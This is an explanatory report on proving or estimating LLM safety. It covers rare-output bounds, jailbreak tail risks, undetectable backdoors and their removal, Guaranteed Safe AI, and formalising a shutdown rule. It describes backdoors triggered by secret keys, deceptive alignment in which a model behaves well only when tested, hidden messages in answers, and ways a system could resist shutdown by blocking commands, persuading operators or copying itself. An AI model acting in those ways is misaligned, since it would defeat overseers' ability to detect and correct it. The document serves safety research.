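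1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Choose the most promising partial answer, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's internal values resemble those for harmful answers.
3. Extend it with each of the K most likely next tokens.
4. If the classifier flags an extended answer, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it. Then return to step 2.

Suppose the model starts its answer with "Sure" 1% of the time and then names a forbidden chemical in 20% of those cases. That branch adds 0.002 to the total. Flagged branches never overlap, so the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a forbidden answer. A poor guide in step 2 makes the search find less of that probability, but it can't make the total too high.

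The argument works only if, once the beginning of an output is flagged, the output stays forbidden whatever comes next. This is always true for a list of banned words, but a trained classifier might flag the beginning of an answer and then accept the complete answer.

The table shows results for answers of up to 128 tokens, with the model picking from its ten most likely tokens at temperature 1. The search could generate only 1,000 tokens in total. The upper bounds come from random samples generated under the same limit, none of which was forbidden.

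| Model | Banned words | Certain lower bound | Upper bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Three chemicals | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.264 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Three chemicals | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Three hacking tools | 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.092 |

For Llama and the chemicals, the true probability could therefore be anywhere from about one in 2.4 million to one in 19. The upper bounds are loose because 1,000 tokens allow very few complete answers. The upper bound for Phi-4 is what 12 answers with no forbidden output would give.

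The lower bound proves that the model can break the rule, but a safety case requires an upper bound on the probability that it will. A search could in principle produce a guaranteed upper bound by finding complete harmless answers and subtracting their total probability from 1. But even if each token had a 90% chance, a 128-token answer would have a probability of only about one in 720,000, so the search would have to find an enormous number of answers to account for most of the probability.

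*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes LLMChecker, a tool that builds the whole tree of possible outputs for a few tokens instead of searching for its worst branches. At each step, LLMChecker keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α, or until it has k of them. It groups all other tokens into a single "rest" state. Storm, a standard model checker, then computes the probability of reaching a state with a given property, stated in the logic PCTL.

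They tried this on models with up to 7 billion parameters and on texts of 2 to 10 tokens, always starting from one fixed opening. In the largest case, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The tree had 255,085 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The probability that the text leaned towards male terms was 3.65%.

That figure is exact for the truncated tree but only a lower bound for the model. At α = 0.8, the rest state can absorb 20% of the remaining probability at every step, and more when the 15-token limit applies. Over five tokens, 67% or more of the probability could go unexamined, so a result of zero doesn't show that the model never produces the output. Using Storm to compute the probability of reaching either a flagged state or the rest state would give a guaranteed upper bound, though a very loose one with these settings.

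The truncation had a visible effect even over two tokens. For Gemma-2B, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and the probability from 0.4% to 0.5%.

### Estimating what ordinary sampling misses

Random sampling works on a model of any size and can cover a whole distribution of prompts, but checking for rare outputs requires many samples. By the calculation used earlier for automata, showing with 99% confidence that forbidden outputs occur at most once in a billion answers takes about 4.6 billion samples with no forbidden outputs among them.

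Several groups have tried to estimate such small probabilities from fewer samples. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, compared methods for estimating how often a transformer would give a particular token the highest score on random prompts, such as strings of Python code. They used models with one, two and four layers, chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they measured the probabilities directly by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts. The rarest tokens would get the highest score only about four times in that many runs, so their measured probabilities are rough.

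Their most accurate methods used *importance sampling*, which draws prompts from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change:

weight of a sample = probability under the real distribution / probability under the altered one

If a prompt is 500 times as likely in the altered distribution as in the original, each forbidden output it triggers counts as 1/500. The estimate is right on average, but it is zero if none of the sampled prompts trigger the output.

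Another of their methods needs no triggering prompt. It takes 65,536 real examples of the model's last internal vector, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. It then counts how many would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than a simple bell-curve fit.

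Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a different method on the same kind of small model. It repeatedly keeps the samples closest to the rare event and generates new ones near them. If each of eight rounds keeps a tenth of the samples, the estimated probability is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. The samples are internal vectors, not prompts, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes the vectors that real prompts produce.

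The new method was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when over- and underestimates counted equally. Wu and Hilton's pairing method could do better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating may be the better error for a forbidden output, where a missed risk is worse than a false alarm.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea of successive rounds to large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its tool needs only the model's answers, as few as 200. The tool estimates how often prompts lead to extremely long answers or, for the open-weight models, to endless repetition. It creates the prompts by converting random numbers to nearby tokens of another model, so they needn't resemble anything a user would type. Eshra and colleagues therefore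 say that the results are for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

Checking only one answer per prompt can also miss many forbidden outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they compared the model's most likely answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

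| Model | Requests with a harmful most likely answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another trained model judged which answers were harmful, so some of the rare cases may be its mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

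Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time by altering the model's internal values so that it complies more often, sampling from the altered model, and reweighting the results. This gave a similar estimate with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability of compliance by several orders of magnitude, so we could infer little about a paraphrase from even a perfect bound for the original prompt.

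### Backdoors that no test can find

All these estimates assume that the forbidden output is rare by accident. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key control a model's output by slightly changing its input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could then sell applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval.

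They prove two main results about classifiers. In the *black-box* version, the tester can run the model on any input but cannot look inside. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest trainer can turn any classifier h into a backdoored classifier h′ with these properties:

- With the key, one can change any input slightly so that h′ gives a chosen answer.
- Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can query both h and h′ has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which they differ.

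An efficient algorithm here is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

In the *white-box* version, the tester also sees every weight and the training data, and still cannot efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of model, neither of which is a transformer. One is built on random Fourier features, and the other has a single hidden layer of random ReLUs. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices, or about finding a hidden pattern in random data, are hard.

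The black-box theorem implies that equivalence testing by queries fails for h and h′. Almost any input is close to another on which the two classifiers disagree, but a tester who could find such an input efficiently could also break the signature scheme. Random sampling would show correctly that h and h′ almost never disagree on random inputs, but someone with the key can choose inputs on which they do.

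Verification was already known to be NP-hard in the worst case, but that left open whether hard cases would come up in practice. Here an attacker can produce one on demand. The white-box version also limits verifiers that inspect the weights. Suppose an efficient, sound verifier could prove that clean models of one of these kinds are robust to small input changes. It could never prove this for a backdoored model, which isn't robust, so its output would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore almost always fail on clean models too, even if they are robust.

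A low estimated probability of a forbidden output doesn't rule out a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior triggered by a secret key. Wu and Hilton point out that nobody can feasibly find an input that makes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, give a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function's outputs as random. A similar estimate for a backdoor might be correct and extremely small, but someone who holds the key could still trigger it.

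Hidden behaviour can arise without an attacker planting it. Wu and Hilton also discuss *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. Some recent models have produced text during evaluations suggesting that they were being tested. If a model can distinguish test prompts from real ones, a test that finds no forbidden outputs does not limit how often they occur in use, because the two sets of prompts come from different distributions. Wu and Hilton propose estimating the risk over a distribution wide enough to include every prompt the model might meet, but the forbidden behaviour could then be far too rare for current methods to measure.

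### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it. Further training may not be enough, because the 2022 paper shows that its black-box backdoors can survive it. The user can also add random noise to the input several times and combine the model's answers, which can work if the user knows how large the attacker's changes to the input are. But an attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it, for instance by corrupting the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input.

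Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid relying on nearby inputs. They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 30 + 50, pick a random number, such as 17, and use the program for three steps:

30 + 17 = 47

50 − 17 = 33

47 + 33 = 80

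Each step is wrong about 15% of the time, so the whole calculation fails at most about 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if nobody knows which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same trick can work on a model if the right answers are known to be close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. The defence computes the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to several other inputs. Each of these looks like an ordinary random input, so it is unlikely to trigger the backdoor. For some functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees, Goldwasser and colleagues can build an entire clean model. Both methods provably give essentially the same result whether or not the original model had a backdoor.

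The guarantee holds however the attacker built the backdoor, but only if the model is accurate on average and the true answers have the right structure. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that no such defence can work for every distribution of inputs and answers. In their example of a tax-fraud classifier, someone would have to justify the claim that fraud is close to a simple function of the tax return. Nobody has identified a comparable structure in the acceptable answers a language model could give to arbitrary prompts.

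## The proposal to require proofs of safety for advanced AI

Nobody can yet verify a large language model directly, but some researchers want proofs of safety for the most capable AI systems. They hope to get them by proving properties of something simpler than the model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to give quantitative evidence that a system is safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. The 17 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

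### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. The table shows some of the levels.

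| Part | Low | Intermediate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in ordinary language that an AI system interprets | 3: handwritten conditions for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
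| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" counts only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 as strong enough. A sound network verifier reaches level 9 for the properties it proves, but those properties are usually narrow. The ten ACAS Xu properties, for example, are at level 3 on the paper's specification scale.

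### From outputs to outcomes

Most proofs about networks relate inputs to outputs, as the ACAS Xu properties do, and don't cover what happens after the network gives its output. Bak and Tran added equations of aircraft motion, which are a small world model, to search for collisions.

For a *policy*, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the general claim to prove is:

for every world model w in W, Pr[the policy breaks the specification in w] ≤ p

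The set W may contain many models of the world, because nobody knows exactly how the world works. People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model could allow each person a range of behaviours. The proof would then have to hold for every behaviour in that range.

Such a proof is only as good as the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a verifier has proved the policy safe for n steps. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least:

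(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but about 37% for 1,000. One remedy is to run the system for a limited time, then shut it down unless the verifier approves another period.

### Checking each answer instead of the model

The proof need not involve the weights of a large model. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, a language model translates programs from C to Rust. The specification requires the two programs to behave the same and the new one to be free of certain security flaws. This is translation validation with a language model in place of the compiler, so the verifier only has to examine the programs.

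Steve Omohundro, another co-author, calls such a checker a *gatekeeper*. The AI system must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper blocks any action whose proof fails. Omohundro described this in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). He also agreed there that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. Ammann, also a co-author, says the approach does not seek guarantees about large models.

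A simpler controller can also serve as a backup, as in a run-time shield. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two.

A correct answer might still carry a hidden message. To limit this, Ammann proposes proving that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI system can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. But a C program has many correct translations, so the specification would need another rule to pick one. Ammann also allows a looser version, which limits how much information the choice among correct answers can carry.

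### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, objects that the proofs would apply to simplified models of the world and not to the world itself. Engineers proved that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain faults, but no proof covered the landing or a defective transistor. Dickson adds that a model would need detailed data about starting conditions, and such data are often unavailable.

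Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact as long as the outcomes it allows include everything that could really happen, just as bound propagation gives a range that includes every value a neuron could take. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

Dickson and Ammann disagree about how proofs of safety would work for viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann proposes checking every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, much as loose bounds fail to prove some true properties. It also covers only infection, so a DNA sequence that encodes a poison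 could pass.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving DNA safe would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that the proof could be much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the DNA-making machine produces nothing else. A computer can check whether the machine meets that specification, but the proof would not show that the listed sequences are safe.

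### Can anyone define harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "never gives harmful advice" would be very hard to specify for a chatbot. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. A rule could instead forbid only advice the model believes is harmful, but nobody can reliably extract a network's beliefs. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary cases but fail when a capable system optimises for it. Dickson concludes that we shouldn't expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform anyone.

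Ammann accepts this objection for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, but she replies that many valuable systems need only a narrower specification, such as a list of states that an electricity grid must never enter. She also argues that other approaches to AI safety have the same gap between what people mean and what they specify, and that outsiders can at least inspect a formal specification. This is a good answer for electricity grids, but it doesn't cover most uses of language models.

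### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that with a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

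In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates use narrow, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show that it matters. This criticism is harder to answer, because success with electricity grids would be little evidence that the approach could work for a general assistant. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system in use would be pointless if the system's guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong.

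Researchers also disagree about whether people would keep AI systems restricted to answering formal questions. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a simple loop that carries out a tool's suggestions turns the tool into an agent. Omohundro agrees that this is a danger and concludes that important infrastructure needs gatekeepers, but gatekeepers would protect only the systems they guard.

### What the British programme has produced

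Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The main attempt to provide one is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through gatekeepers.

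That plan has changed. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. General AI models had also improved faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that it no longer made sense to pay a team to develop specialised AI for the work. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that team to tools for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs.

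The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is funding eight projects in this area, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. It dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further call for proposals, in which a separate team will attack each verified system to test it. Decisions on that call are due on 30 November 2026.

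Most results so far are groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, seven of which have closed. It has not announced an AI system with the kind of guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues described.

Verified software could still limit the damage a hostile person or AI system can do. Ammann notes that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a helicopter. But a proof that a firewall works does not establish anything about the aims of an AI system behind it.

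### Writing "accept shutdown" as a specification

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. The draft is 37 pages long and should guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). One of its rules is that models must accept shutdown (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

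A rule like this is at about level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, because a trained model has to interpret ordinary language. A formal version would have to define at least four things. The definitions below are illustrative and do not come from Microsoft.

| What to define | A possible definition | Could a network verifier check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The command | A message with an authorised person's digital signature, which sets an input c to 1 | No, but ordinary software can check the signature and set c |
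| Compliance | Whenever c = 1, the network's next action is "stop" | Yes, for a small network |
| Resistance through side effects | Nothing the system does makes a later shutdown less likely to work | No, this needs a world model |
| Later copies | The command also stops every copy or successor that the system has created | No, this needs a model of every machine they could run on |

The compliance condition has the same form as the ACAS Xu properties:

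c = 1 ⟹ score(stop) > score(a) for every other action a

Even for this condition, somebody has to decide what "stop" means. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air will crash, so it should probably land first, but landing gives it time to do other things.

A system could also satisfy this condition by blocking the command, because c would then never become 1. The specification therefore has to cover what the system does beforehand. One option is to compare its behaviour with doing nothing:

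Pr[shutdown works, given the system's actions] ≥ Pr[shutdown works, if the system does nothing] − ε

Estimating these probabilities requires modeling both the computers and the people in charge, since the system might talk an operator out of sending the shutdown command. Persuasion is also hard to classify. For example, an honest warning that a shutdown would crash a drone makes the shutdown less likely, so the specification must define whether such a warning counts as resistance.

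To prevent copying, engineers could prove that the operating system never lets the AI system start another program or send its weights elsewhere. This would be a proof about ordinary software, like the proof for the seL4 kernel, and would cover only machines running that software. The specification would also have to say whether a new model trained on the old one's outputs counts as a successor.

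Engineers could also enforce shutdown without relying on the model's cooperation. The model's actions could pass through a small supervisor program that blocks them all after a valid shutdown command, and a software verifier could prove that the supervisor always does so. This proof would show that the model can't act through the supervisor after the command, but not that the model won't resist shutdown. Dalrymple and colleagues list hardware with a remote off switch among the easier near-term goals.

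### What AI-written proofs change

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version of the proof in Lean followed the next day, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Ammann had cited a 63% success rate on a standard test of automated theorem proving as a sign of rapid progress.

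Writing proofs is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was when Dalrymple and colleagues made their proposal. As with the LLVM proofs, Lean checks the result. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case.

Lean can't check whether a specification matches what people meant. An AI system could correctly prove the compliance condition for a model that blocks the shutdown command. Ammann writes that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit. AI can help by suggesting counterexamples to a draft specification. But Ammann doesn't want AI to build world models entirely on its own, because a mistaken or misaligned system could introduce errors.

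Size also remains a problem. Mathematical theorems are usually short to state, but a statement about a particular network includes all its weights, and it may not have a short proof either. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that "no" answers to such problems don't always have short proofs. If they are right, some networks satisfy properties that no AI system could prove briefly, however good it is at mathematics. This is a worst case, but Gross and colleagues met a similar difficulty in small trained transformers, where they found no short explanation of why many small errors cancel.

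Ammann hopes that *neural certificates* will make some of these proofs easier. For example, an AI system that controls a machine might train a function whose value falls at every step until the machine reaches a safe state. Checking such a function is easier than finding it, but the verifier still has to cover every state the machine could be in.

### The evidence that developers use now

For their most capable models, developers rely on tests, monitoring and expert judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case for low risk from misalignment on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. These are judgements, not proved limits on how likely either problem is. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

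METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions.

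The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to much more internal data, again judged the risk of catastrophe low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
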